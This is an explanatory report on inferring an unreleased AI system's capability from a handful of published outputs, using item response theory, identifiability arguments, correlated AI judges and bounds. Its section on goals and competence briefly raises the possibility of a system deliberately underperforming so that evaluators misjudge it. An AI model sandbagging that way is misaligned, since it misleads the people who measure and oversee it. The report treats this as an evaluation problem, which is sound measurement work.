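# Inferring an Unknown AI System's Capability from a Few of Its Outputs

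## The problem and the statistical models used on it

Latent-trait models use statistics to estimate a trait that nobody can observe directly, such as a pupil's ability in mathematics, from a pattern of right and wrong answers. Psychologists and testing agencies developed them for school and intelligence tests, and over the past decade researchers have applied them to AI systems. Usually the researcher has access to the system, chooses the questions and records every answer.

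An outside evaluator often has much less evidence. Suppose a company describes an AI system that it does not intend to release and publishes ten of its outputs: some mathematical proofs, a few programs, and a handful of answers to hard exam questions. The evaluator finds that seven are correct and three are wrong, and wants to know how capable the system is, but cannot ask it any more questions.

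A 70% success rate is close to useless by itself, because it depends on both the system's ability and the difficulty of the tasks. A strong system on research problems and a weak one on school exercises can both get seven out of ten. Truong, Tu and colleagues point out in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* that average scores are comparable only between tests of similar difficulty. Such tests are often hard to build, even for an evaluator in full control of the testing. For instance, two equally able web-browsing agents may run into different sequences of pages, one harder than the other.

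### The Rasch model

The simplest way to separate ability from difficulty is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It assigns each system a number θ, its ability, and each item (any question or task with a scored outcome) a number b, its difficulty. Both numbers lie on the same scale, and the chance of success P depends only on the gap between them:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

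When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 12% when it is two units below. The units are called logits because the model sets the natural logarithm of the odds of success equal to θ − b. Each extra logit of ability therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Now take the ten outputs. Seven successes to three failures are odds of 2.33, and the natural logarithm of 2.33 is 0.85. If all ten tasks have difficulty 0, the ability that makes this record most likely is therefore 0.85. If they are research problems with difficulty 3, it is 3.85. If they are exercises with difficulty −2, it is −1.15. The same record has produced estimates five logits apart. On a task of difficulty 0, a system with ability 3.85 would succeed 98% of the time, and a system with ability −1.15 would succeed 24% of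 the time. (Ten answers also leave a wide margin of error around each estimate, even when the difficulties are known exactly.)

In the model, the ratio of two systems' odds of success on the same item depends only on the difference between their abilities, because the item's difficulty cancels. Rasch called this property specific objectivity, and it matters for comparing systems that were not given the same test. It holds only where the model fits the data, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, attaches that condition to every such comparison.

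The zero point of the scale is a convention, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. An ability of 3.85 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing what the scale is anchored to.

### The two-parameter model

Rasch's formula treats all items as equally informative. The two-parameter model gives each item a second number, its discrimination a, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

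P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The research group Epoch AI uses this form for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) on one scale, according to its *Overview*. The index treats a whole benchmark as the item, so the formula gives an expected score instead of a chance of success. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of identical difficulty. A model needs about 13 more index points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, but about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of nearly equal capability much better, if their capability is near its difficulty. Models far above that level all score close to 100% and models far below it close to 0%, so the benchmark cannot separate the models within either group.

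When tasks differ in discrimination, the ability estimate depends on which seven of the ten outputs were correct. Suppose all ten tasks have difficulty 0, but five are sharp (a = 2) and five are blunt (a = 0.5). A system that solves all the sharp tasks and two blunt ones gets an estimated ability of 1.33. A system that solves all the blunt tasks and two sharp ones gets 0.05. The statistician Allan Birnbaum (1968) showed in *Some Latent Trait Models* that a weighted count of the successes, with each task's discrimination as its weight, contains all the information about ability in a set of outputs. In the Rasch model the weights are equal, so the plain count is enough.

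Specialists in psychological measurement still disagree about which model to prefer. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes a Rasch school that treats equal discrimination as a requirement of measurement and discards items that violate it. Its opponents fit whichever model describes the data, arguing that discarding items also discards information. Birnbaum already had evidence that real items differ in discrimination. In data from 3,805 examinees on five tests, the correlation between success on an item and the total score varied across items about five times as much as sampling error would explain. This dispute is secondary for an evaluator with ten outputs, because using either model requires knowing the item difficulties.

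### From school tests to language models

Frederic Lord, at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, set out much of the theory in the early 1950s, using a curve from the normal distribution to link ability to the chance of success. Rasch published his model in 1960. Birnbaum replaced Lord's curve with the logistic one above, which is easier to work with and, after rescaling, differs from it by less than 0.01 at every point. His chapter also identifies Rasch's model as the special case in which all items discriminate equally. These models are together called item response theory, or IRT. Large testing programmes adopted them mainly from the 1980s, once they had the computers and software to fit them.

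Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, applied the method to language-processing software, to their knowledge for the first time. They recruited about 1,000 crowd workers for each of two sets of 90 sentence pairs. The workers judged whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. After fitting item difficulties to these answers, the researchers scored a neural network on the same scale. On contradictions, the network's accuracy was 87.9% for pairs that earlier annotators had labelled unanimously and 78.9% for harder pairs on which one annotator in five had dissented. Its estimated ability stayed roughly level, as the method is designed to ensure, at 1.54 standard deviations above the average worker on the easier set and 1.78 on the harder one. This comparison assumes that the two groups of workers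 were alike, because the researchers fitted the sets separately.

Collecting a thousand human answers per item is a lot of work. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) instead estimated item difficulties from the answers of many machine-learning models, and compared them on two language tasks with difficulties fitted to human answers. Most current work on AI also estimates difficulty from models' answers.

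Before estimating a new system's ability, researchers estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination from the answers of many other test-takers. This step is called calibration. Truong and colleagues calibrated items from 25 datasets on the answers of 184 language models. They then estimated a model's ability from 50 items and predicted which of 50 other items it would get right. In pairs of one solved and one failed item, the Rasch predictions ranked the solved item higher 78% of the time. The model's raw average scored 50% on this measure, but the comparison is a little unfair because an average assigns every new item the same chance of being solved and so cannot rank them. The 78% result depended entirely on having the other models' answers.

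Calibration for AI also suffers from a shortage of test-takers, a problem that school testing mostly avoids. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) note in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that the precision of calibration depends mainly on the number of distinct test-takers, and an AI evaluation may have only tens or hundreds of models. Asking the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't add a test-taker.

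### What the models assume

An estimate of θ can be read as a system's capability only if success on all the items depends on a single ability. This is never quite true of AI systems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Epoch index, states that one number cannot cleanly capture capability and that it uses one for simplicity. Its single scale, fitted to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, still does fairly well, explaining on average 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. But its errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. An evaluator whose ten outputs are mostly proofs has evidence about the system's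 ability to prove things, and needs a further argument to draw conclusions about its general capability.

The models also assume that answers are independent once ability is given. For a system of known ability, solving one item should not change the estimated chance that it solves the next, and the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the separate answers. This assumption fails when items share context. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the examples of several questions about one reading passage and several items built on one prompt template. Ten proofs that all rely on the same new lemma would be a more extreme case. They would all be correct or all be wrong, so they provide roughly as much evidence as one item, and counting them as ten makes the margin of error far too narrow.

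Finally, two systems of equal ability must have an equal chance of answering an item correctly. This condition fails if only one of them saw the question during training. Truong and Koyejo observe that the format of the prompt can also favour one system over another. Difficulty for people is an especially unreliable guide here, since some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI models. *A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index* tries to handle this mismatch by replacing the single scale with four.

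Takayama and Shimizu combined two public collections of results on the same benchmark and found that estimated ability differed systematically between the two testing procedures. They therefore define ability as performance within a stated benchmark domain and procedure, and warn against reading it as general intelligence.

### Designed tests and passive observation

All of the studies above used data from designed tests, in which someone chose the items, set the conditions and recorded the attempts. Such a test produces a table with one row per system and one column per item, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data* treats as the basic data structure of AI evaluation. The evaluator with ten published outputs is limited to passive observation, which means seeing outputs without having chosen the items, the conditions or what gets reported.

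- Calibrated items. If a published proof settles a problem that no other system has attempted, there are no other answers from which to estimate its difficulty.
- A full record of attempts. Seven correct out of ten means one thing if the system attempted ten tasks, and something else if the company picked these ten from a thousand. The number of items and attempts behind the reported results is the denominator, and outsiders rarely see it.
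- Controlled conditions. The evaluator may not know the prompts, tools, settings and computing effort used to draw out the performance (the elicitation), or the software around the model that prompts it and checks its answers (the harness).
- Often, an answer key. A multiple-choice question comes with one. A long proof or a piece of legal advice needs an expert judge, whose mistakes then enter the record as the system's successes or failures.

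Missing results matter even in orderly data. LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems, has results for 72 models, but only 88.8% of the table is filled because older models were tested on earlier, smaller versions of the set. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that the pattern of gaps is therefore related to ability, since newer models tend to be more capable. These gaps at least appear as empty cells, whereas an outsider can't see where a company has left failures unpublished.

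On tests of AI agents, which act over many steps with tools, the lab treats the model and its harness together as the test-taker, since the harness contributes substantially to the result. An estimate of ability, θ, from published agent work therefore describes the model and harness together. The same model in a plain chat window may do much worse.

Passive observation also rules out repeated testing. An evaluator with access can give the same question a hundred times to a model that has no memory between sessions, whereas a person would remember it. The evaluator can then measure the model's chance of success on each item directly and check whether those chances fit the additive pattern that the Rasch model requires. A published output doesn't allow this because it is a single sample, and it may be the best of many.

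The two situations sometimes overlap. If three of the ten outputs answer questions from a public benchmark, other systems' results can supply the difficulties for those three. This fixes the calibration for those questions, but the denominator is still unknown. Collections such as the AI Incident Database are an extreme case. Stanford AIMS Lab finds that the database's 1,404 reports of things going wrong do not map cleanly onto a table of systems and items.

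### Capability, identity and size

People discussing an unreleased or anonymous system often conflate its capability, identity, and size. An estimate of θ is direct evidence only of its capability. Epoch AI fits its index to benchmark results alone, without assuming how a model's capability relates to its developer or the computing power used to create it.

The estimates in Ho and colleagues show how little one can infer about a system's developer or size from its capability. They put Claude 3 Opus, the top model of Anthropic's Claude 3 family, at 1.67; GPT-4o-mini, the small model in OpenAI's GPT-4o family, at 1.66; and OpenAI's original GPT-4 of March 2023 at 1.60. An outsider who knew that an anonymous system's capability was exactly 1.66 would still not know who made it or whether it was big. Size is the harder of the two to infer, because training methods improve and a given capability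 takes less computing power each year. Ho and colleagues estimate that improvement separately, after fitting capability.

Evidence of a system's identity is more likely to be found in results that the single scale doesn't explain. For example, a system that is better at code and worse at images than its overall ability predicts somewhat resembles the Claude models of 2025, whatever its θ. Ho and colleagues call such patterns weak evidence that laboratories optimize for different things, and they are probably even weaker evidence of identity. Identifying an anonymous model can be a quicker way to establish its capability, because if others have already tested that model, their results apply as long as it is running under similar conditions.

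## What cannot be recovered from outputs alone

An evaluator who has ten published outputs could make some estimates more precise by collecting more. In the Rasch model, seven successes on ten tasks of equal, known difficulty give an ability estimate with a standard error of about 0.7 logits. With 700 successes on a thousand such tasks, the error falls to 0.07. But some problems would remain even after a million outputs, because very different systems could have produced the same outputs.

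A quantity is identifiable if different values of it always imply different probabilities for the data, so that unlimited data of the kind observed would determine its value. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for IRT models of language models. A quantity is not identifiable if two values of it give every possible record the same probability. More data of the same kind can't distinguish between these values, so the evaluator needs a different kind of information.

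### Ability without a reference point

The zero point of the ability scale is arbitrary, since adding a constant to every ability θ and every difficulty b leaves θ − b unchanged. In the two-parameter model the unit is also arbitrary, since doubling every θ and b while halving every discrimination a leaves a(θ − b) unchanged.

Researchers usually set the zero point and unit of an ability scale by convention, for example by giving the tested systems an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1.5 then means 1.5 standard deviations above the average of the systems the researchers chose to test. Stanford AIMS Lab compares the scale to degrees Celsius. Differences between abilities can be meaningful, but it is never meaningful to call one system "twice as capable" as another.

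Measuring several abilities introduces a further ambiguity, which the review *Item Response Theory* (2021) calls rotational indeterminacy. Suppose success depends on the sum of two abilities, each multiplied by a weight specific to the item. A system with abilities (2, 0) facing an item with weights (1, 0) gets a total of 2. Rotating both pairs by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.41) and (0.71, 0.71), and the total is still 2. The same answers therefore fit both a system that is strong in one ability and average in the other, and a system that is equally strong in two blends of those abilities. Researchers can remove the ambiguity by specifying in advance which items depend on which ability.

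Qu and colleagues prove that when many systems have answered the same items, every solution that fits the data equally well ranks the systems in the same order, under mild conditions. This guarantee doesn't extend to an unreleased system with its own set of tasks. Suppose systems A and B answered entirely different tasks, and nobody knows how difficult any of them are. Adding 3 to A's ability and to the difficulty of each of A's tasks, while leaving B and its tasks unchanged, doesn't change any probability of success, but it can move A from below B to above it. Even unlimited attempts by A at its own tasks would reveal only the gaps between its ability and each task's difficulty, so the evaluator would learn which tasks are harder for A but not how able A is.

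The repair is to include items of known difficulty. In the Rasch model one such item fixes the zero point. The two-parameter model needs a second known difficulty, or the first item's discrimination, to fix the unit as well. (An accurate estimate takes many more items.)

The calibrated items also have to be fair to the new system. Psychologists call it differential item functioning when an item is easier for one group than for another group of equal ability. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) shows that adding a constant to one group's ability, and subtracting a matching amount from that group's advantage on every item, leaves the data unchanged. An AI system's uniformly high score could therefore come from greater ability or from having seen all the questions in training. To distinguish the two, the evaluator needs at least one item known to be free of the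 advantage, such as a question written after the system's training ended.

### Successes without a count of attempts

Now suppose the difficulties are known, but the company tries each task N times and publishes an output if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

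1 − (1 − p)^N

Very different systems can have the same chance:

| Attempts per task (N) | Success rate per attempt (p) | Chance of at least one success | Ability minus difficulty (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 50% | −2.6 |
| 100 | 0.0069 | 50% | −5.0 |

An outsider who knows that a company's AI system solved half of its tasks, but not how many attempts it made, can't tell how capable the system is. Every tenfold increase in the number of attempts lowers the implied ability by roughly 2.3 logits.

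If the company also hides the tasks on which every attempt failed, every published output is correct whatever p is, so a perfect record is no evidence of reliability. The outsider has only the number of successes to go on. Suppose the company tried an unknown number of tasks once each and published seven successes. The probability of getting exactly seven is highest if there were seven tasks and p = 1, meaning that the system never fails and the company hid nothing. If p is instead 7 divided by the number of tasks, the probability is 0.27 for ten tasks and 0.15 for either a hundred or a thousand, so the data barely distinguish the last two cases. The standard method of estimation, which chooses the number of tasks and the p that make the data most likely, would therefore give the most flattering answer available.

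Statisticians face the same problem when they estimate a population's size from the individuals who appear on a list. They don't know the population's size or the chance that a member is listed. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) point out that the model technically meets the standard definition of identifiability, since each pair of values implies a different distribution of counts. But the statistician sees only one count, and no estimator based on it gets reliably closer to the truth as the population grows.

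Several counts from the same process would help somewhat, because the variance of a binomial count divided by its mean equals 1 − p, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. But when p is small, this ratio is too close to 1 to distinguish one small value of p from another. *Posterior analysis of n in the binomial (n,p) problem* (2018) notes that p and the number of attempts, n, become indistinguishable in the limit where n grows and p shrinks while their product stays fixed. A company that makes thousands of attempts at very hard problems is close to that limit.

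Population researchers usually address this problem by using several lists and measuring how much they overlap. A company's own selection of outputs is a single list, so it has no overlap to measure. Even with several lists, researchers must make an untestable assumption about how the people on the lists relate to the people on none. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues warn that different assumptions can fit the observed data identically yet give arbitrarily different totals, and that researchers should produce no estimate when they cannot justify any assumption.

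The formula also assumes that every task has the same p. When tasks differ, the correct value is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over the tasks, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) explains. Bay and Yearick prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) that this average is always lower than the value the formula gives for the average p. For example, if half the tasks have p = 0.134 and the other half are impossible, the average p is still 0.067, but ten attempts at each task solve only 38% of the tasks instead of 50%.

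Bay and Yearick also distinguish producing a correct answer from identifying it. A company with an automatic proof checker can make a hundred attempts and publish the one that passes. Someone using the same model without a checker has to choose among the attempts, for instance by taking the most common answer, which fails whenever that answer is wrong. A published success may therefore depend heavily on the checker.

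To judge a system from its successes, readers also need to know how many problems and attempts produced them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tested AI on 68 open mathematical conjectures, reports that 63 remain open, that about 3% of attempts succeeded and that each attempt cost $300, which works out to roughly $10,000 per solution. Companies don't always supply these figures. According to *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026), one release in August 2026 gave the cost per problem but not the number of problems tried.

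### System, prompter and editor

A published output is often the work of people as well as of a model. Someone wrote the prompts, and someone may have corrected or rewritten the result. The simplest way to represent this is to let each contributor add to the log-odds:

log-odds of success = system + prompter + editor − difficulty

If one team prompts and edits everything, the outputs determine only the sum of the first three terms. Suppose that sum is 2 on tasks of difficulty 0, so that 88% of the outputs are correct. The system might contribute all of it and would then do equally well without the team. Or it might contribute −1, with the prompter adding 2 and the editor 1, and would then succeed only 27% of the time by itself. The published outputs would be equally likely in both cases.

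Crossing teams with systems separates the terms. Suppose two teams each work with two systems, on tasks of difficulty 0, and the log-odds of success are as follows:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Team B | 0.5 | −0.5 |

System X is 1 logit better than system Y under either team, and team A adds 1.5 logits more than team B with either system. If the contributions are additive, results from any three of the four system-team pairings are enough to calculate both differences, and the fourth provides a check. But if team A had worked only with X and team B only with Y, we would see only a combined difference of 2.5 logits and could not tell how much came from the system and how much from the team.

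The crossed design still gives only the differences between systems and between teams, since adding 1 to both systems' effects and subtracting 1 from both teams' effects leaves the predicted scores unchanged. To say how good a system is by itself, the evaluator also needs a reference condition, such as a fixed plain prompt with no editing. Separating the editor's effect from the prompter's takes one more comparison, and the easiest is to score the same outputs before and after editing.

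Public leaderboards for coding agents rarely test the same language model in several harnesses, which makes it hard to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, treating ability as the sum of effects from the language model, the harness and the particular pairing. It attributed 53% of the variation in ability to the language model, 38% to the harness and 9% to the pairing. However, 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, so this split depended heavily on the statistical assumptions. In a subset of 35 runs, where every model had run in at least two harnesses and every harness with at least two models, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%. These estimates are imprecise because the subset has only ten models and ten harnesses (the interval for the language model runs from 54% to 93%). A benchmark of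 terminal tasks with more overlap between models and harnesses gave a similar result, with 88% for the language model.

Bulut also tested whether the separated model terms measure model ability. Many models have been run in the terminal benchmark's reference harness. Model terms estimated without those runs correlated 0.95 with the abilities measured in the reference harness. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) had reported 0.974 for a similar comparison, but its estimates included the reference runs, which makes a high correlation more likely.

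The effects of the model and the harness were not strictly additive on either benchmark, although they were close. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in one company's harness. GPT-4o got one of its worst in the same harness, 26%, compared with 38% to 39% in two others. For a combination nobody had run, adding the separate model and harness terms predicted the SWE-bench success rate with an average error of 7.4 percentage points if both the model and the harness had appeared in other runs, and 11.2 points if only one had. An outsider looking at an unreleased model in an unfamiliar harness has seen neither before.

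These results come from software harnesses on coding tasks. Teams chose their own combinations, so Bulut does not interpret the shares as causal effects. The results are weak evidence about how much a mathematician adds by reworking a model's proof.

The same algebra applies to the wording of a single question. In *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, Jo and Wilson (2025) write a model's performance on a question as its true performance plus an effect of the phrasing. Raising one term and lowering the other by the same amount gives identical data. To separate them, Jo and Wilson ask each question in many phrasings and assume that the phrasing effects average out to zero. A published output normally comes with one wording at most, so this method normally can't be applied to it. In their experiments, the original wording moved estimated performance by up to 15 percentage points in either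 direction.

### Goals and competence

So far, this report has treated a wrong answer as evidence that the system lacks ability, which assumes the system was trying to answer correctly. A system may give a short, wrong answer to a hard question because it doesn't know the material, because its training rewarded brevity, or because its developer limited how much computation it could use.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this ambiguity in people, asking whether a machine could learn what someone wants by watching what they do. They model an agent as a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents the agent's goals by scoring every action in every situation. The planner contains all the agent's competence and biases. It turns the reward function into a policy, a complete rule for what the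 agent does in each situation, and an observer sees only this policy.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal. A chess player who loses every game may be a terrible player who wants to win or a superb one who wants to lose. More generally, if a planner and reward function explain the behaviour, the same pair with both signs reversed explains it equally well.

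Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simple explanations doesn't help, when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy. Some absurd explanations contain little else, such as that the agent has no goals and just follows the policy, or that its only goal is to do exactly what it does. They are therefore about as short as an explanation can be. An explanation that people would find reasonable also has to specify the agent's particular biases, which probably makes it longer. This last step is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. The whole result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one can always design a language in which a favourite explanation is short.

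The observer in the theorem already knows what the agent would do in every situation, which is far more than ten outputs reveal. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't remove the ambiguity, so the observer has to bring in outside assumptions about the agent's goals or rationality. People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people already share such assumptions. For an AI system, the evaluator might rely on the developer's account of the training, or on the instructions and effort settings behind each output. Outputs alone also can't rule out that a system is deliberately underperforming.

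The division between goals and competence matters when an evaluator wants to predict what the system could do if someone gave it a better reason, or a larger budget, to try. It is irrelevant to predicting what the system will do under the same instructions and settings, because ability here means performance under stated conditions.

### Judges without an answer key

The calculations above also assume that someone knows which outputs are correct. Without an answer key or a proof checker, the evaluator has to ask people or other AI models to judge the outputs, and then work out how far to trust those judgments.

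Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem in medical records, where several observers may record the same fact about a patient and the true answer is not available. Their method estimates each observer's error rates by guessing the true answers, calculating how often each observer's records differ from that guess, using those error rates to improve the guess, and repeating until the estimates stop changing.

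Agreement between judges can reveal their accuracy if their errors are independent given the true answer. Suppose three such judges, all equally accurate, mark outputs as correct or incorrect, and each pair agrees on 82% of them. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each has accuracy q, this happens with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.82 when q is 0.9 or 0.1. An evaluator who assumes that the judges do better than chance can therefore conclude, without an answer key, that each is right 90% of the time.

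The argument fails when the judges share errors. Suppose all three form the same first impression of each output, and this impression is right only 60% of the time. Each judge independently reports it in 90% of cases and reports the opposite in the rest. Each pair still agrees on 82% of the outputs, but each judge is right only 58% of the time.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves more generally that if the judges' errors can depend on each other in any way, their votes place no limits on the share of items whose true answer is yes. The votes might follow the same distribution whether the true answer is yes or no, and then any share from 0% to 100% fits them perfectly. Assuming that items whose true answer is yes get at least as many yes votes as the others doesn't help, because the two distributions could still be equal.

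This matters in practice because AI judges' mistakes are related. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten judges decide which of two responses was better. The judges were built from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so averaging the ten judges' error rates is only as precise as averaging about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

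More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' test, three frontier models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that more accurate models agree more when both are wrong. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for item difficulty, which could produce shared errors, using smaller models' mistakes as the measure. The correlation among the frontier judges barely changed on one dataset and fell slightly on another.

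Shared errors also limit the accuracy of a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

An evaluator can measure each judge's error rates directly, and see which mistakes the judges share, by having them grade outputs whose correctness is known by other means. These outputs should come from the system under evaluation. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the work it reads, so rates measured on one agent don't in general carry over to another. A judge who catches most errors in proofs by public models may miss subtler errors in proofs by a stronger, unreleased one.

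### Bounds in place of estimates

Often the evaluator can't get the extra information but can defend a weaker assumption. Partial identification means reporting every value compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. The result is usually a range, which doesn't shrink to a point no matter how much data the evaluator collects.

Chen and colleagues give a range for the true share of correct outputs when a judge grades them. Let w be the share of outputs that the judge accepts. Suppose a validation study shows that the judge accepts at least a share u of correct outputs and rejects at least a share v of incorrect ones. Then the true share of correct outputs lies between (w + v − 1)/v and w/u. A lower limit below 0 is replaced by 0, and an upper limit above 1 by 1. If the judge accepts 70% of a large collection, with u = 0.9 and v = 0.8, then between 62.5% and 77.8% of the collection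 is correct. If the evidence supports only v = 0.5, the lower limit drops to 40%. The calculation does not assume that errors are independent.

Similar reasoning applies when the number of attempts is unknown. If a company solved half of its tasks and guarantees that it made at most ten attempts at each, the average success rate per attempt is between 6.7% and 50%. By Bay and Yearick's inequality, the lower limit holds even if the tasks differ in difficulty, as long as later attempts don't build on earlier ones. If the guarantee is at most a hundred attempts per task, the lower limit is 0.69%, and with no guarantee it falls towards zero.

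If an evaluator assumes that human prompting and editing never made a system's outputs worse, the combined performance is an upper limit on what the system would have done by itself. Heavily edited outputs don't establish a lower limit, however impressive they are.

A verified success sets a lower bound on what the system, its harness and the people involved can do together. A correct proof of a hard theorem shows that they can produce such a proof, even if we later discover failed attempts or odd goals. A system can fail a task because it didn't try, but it could hardly prove a hard theorem without trying. However, a correct multiple-choice answer may be a guess, and a correct proof may be copied from the training data. A single published proof is also little evidence of how often they succeed, since it is compatible with a success rate well below 1%.

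A single failure rarely shows the limit of a system's capability. After one failure at a task, a success rate as high as 95% is still compatible with the result at the usual 5% significance level. Ten independent failures lower that limit to 26%, and about 300 lower it to 1%. Of the conjectures that AI solved in *FrontierMath Erdős*, two were solved in only one of three attempts, so an observer who had seen only one of the failed attempts might have concluded that AI couldn't solve them. Even 300 failures limit the success rate only for the prompt, harness and budget that produced them. To treat them as a limit on the system's capability, the evaluator has to assume that the elicitation was close to the best available and that the system was trying, and published outputs can't establish either.

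## Experiments with known models and calibrated questions

If an evaluator knows exactly how hard each of ten tasks is, has seen every attempt and can trust the marking, the main remaining source of error is the small sample. Researchers who test public models on calibrated questions work under nearly these conditions, so their results are about the best an outsider could hope for.

### The margin of error when difficulty is known

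The two-parameter model determines how large this error is. Let u be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability of the whole record, is a sum over the items:

log L = Σ [u log P + (1 − u) log(1 − P)]

As ability θ rises, each P rises at the rate aP(1 − P), so the slope of the log-likelihood is Σ a(u − P). The best-fitting ability is the one at which this slope is zero. Differentiating once more gives −Σ a²P(1 − P), which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. If it curves sharply, slightly higher or lower abilities fit the record much worse, and the estimate is precise. Statisticians call the sum Σ a²P(1 − P) the Fisher information. The standard error of the ability estimate is approximately

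1 / √(Σ a²P(1 − P))

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) decides which questions to ask a model using the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate.

An item is most informative when the system has an even chance of solving it, because P(1 − P) then reaches its maximum of 0.25. Ten such items with a = 1 have a total information of 2.5, which gives a standard error of 0.63 logits. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.24 logits in each direction, so the system's true chance of success on one of these items could be anywhere from about 22% to 78%.

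Items that are too easy carry less information, and items that are too hard by the same amount lose just as much. With a = 1:

| Ability minus difficulty (logits) | Chance of success | Standard error from ten items | Items needed for an error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.63 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.71 | about 130 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.98 | about 240 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.49 | about 550 |

Discrimination matters even more, because the formula squares it. When a model's ability matches the item's difficulty, an item with a = 2 gives four times as much information as one with a = 1. But when ability and difficulty are three logits apart, the item with a = 2 gives less than a quarter as much as the other.

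Real questions vary much more than this. Takayama and Shimizu fitted a separate scale to each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, using results from about 6,500 models. The average discrimination was 1.93 for questions on high school government and politics but 0.16 for high school mathematics. If ability is expressed in standard deviations of the tested models, a question with a discrimination of 1.93 gives about 150 times as much information at its most informative point as a question with a discrimination of 0.16. Of the 270 mathematics questions, 121 did not separate stronger models from weaker ones. The number of outputs is therefore a poor guide to how much an evaluator can learn from them.

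### Perfect records

The formula fails when every answer is correct, because there is then no finite maximum-likelihood estimate of ability. The probability of ten correct answers is the product of the ten values of P, and each P keeps rising towards 1 as θ rises, so a higher θ always fits the record better.

The record still gives a lower bound on ability. A system with a 74% chance of success on each of ten equally hard items would get all ten right about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), and a system with a lower chance would do so less often. At 95% confidence, then, the system's chance of success on such items is at least 74%, and its ability is at least 1.05 logits above their difficulty.

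A system whose ability is three logits above the difficulty of ten items gets all of them right 62% of the time. A perfect record gives no finite estimate of ability, so the standard error of 1.49 in the table understates the uncertainty.

Researchers usually get around this by adding a prior, which is an assumption about how ability varies among systems, made before seeing the answers. Suppose abilities follow a normal distribution whose mean equals the difficulty of the ten items and whose standard deviation is 1 logit. After ten successes, the most probable ability is 1.63 logits above that difficulty. With a standard deviation of 2, it rises to 2.65. The answers are the same, so the difference of about 1 logit comes entirely from the prior. A prior based on public models also pulls the estimate towards their average, so the estimate could be far too low for an unreleased system much stronger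 than any of them.

### How many questions researchers need

Most research on small samples aims to save money by replacing a full evaluation, which may take tens of thousands of questions, with a short test that gives nearly the same result. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that two early methods, tinyBenchmarks and metabench, used IRT to cut collections of benchmarks to between 1% and 3% of their questions while preserving the ranking of models. tinyBenchmarks groups similar questions and picks a representative from each group, while metabench keeps the questions with the most Fisher information. Both give every model the same short test.

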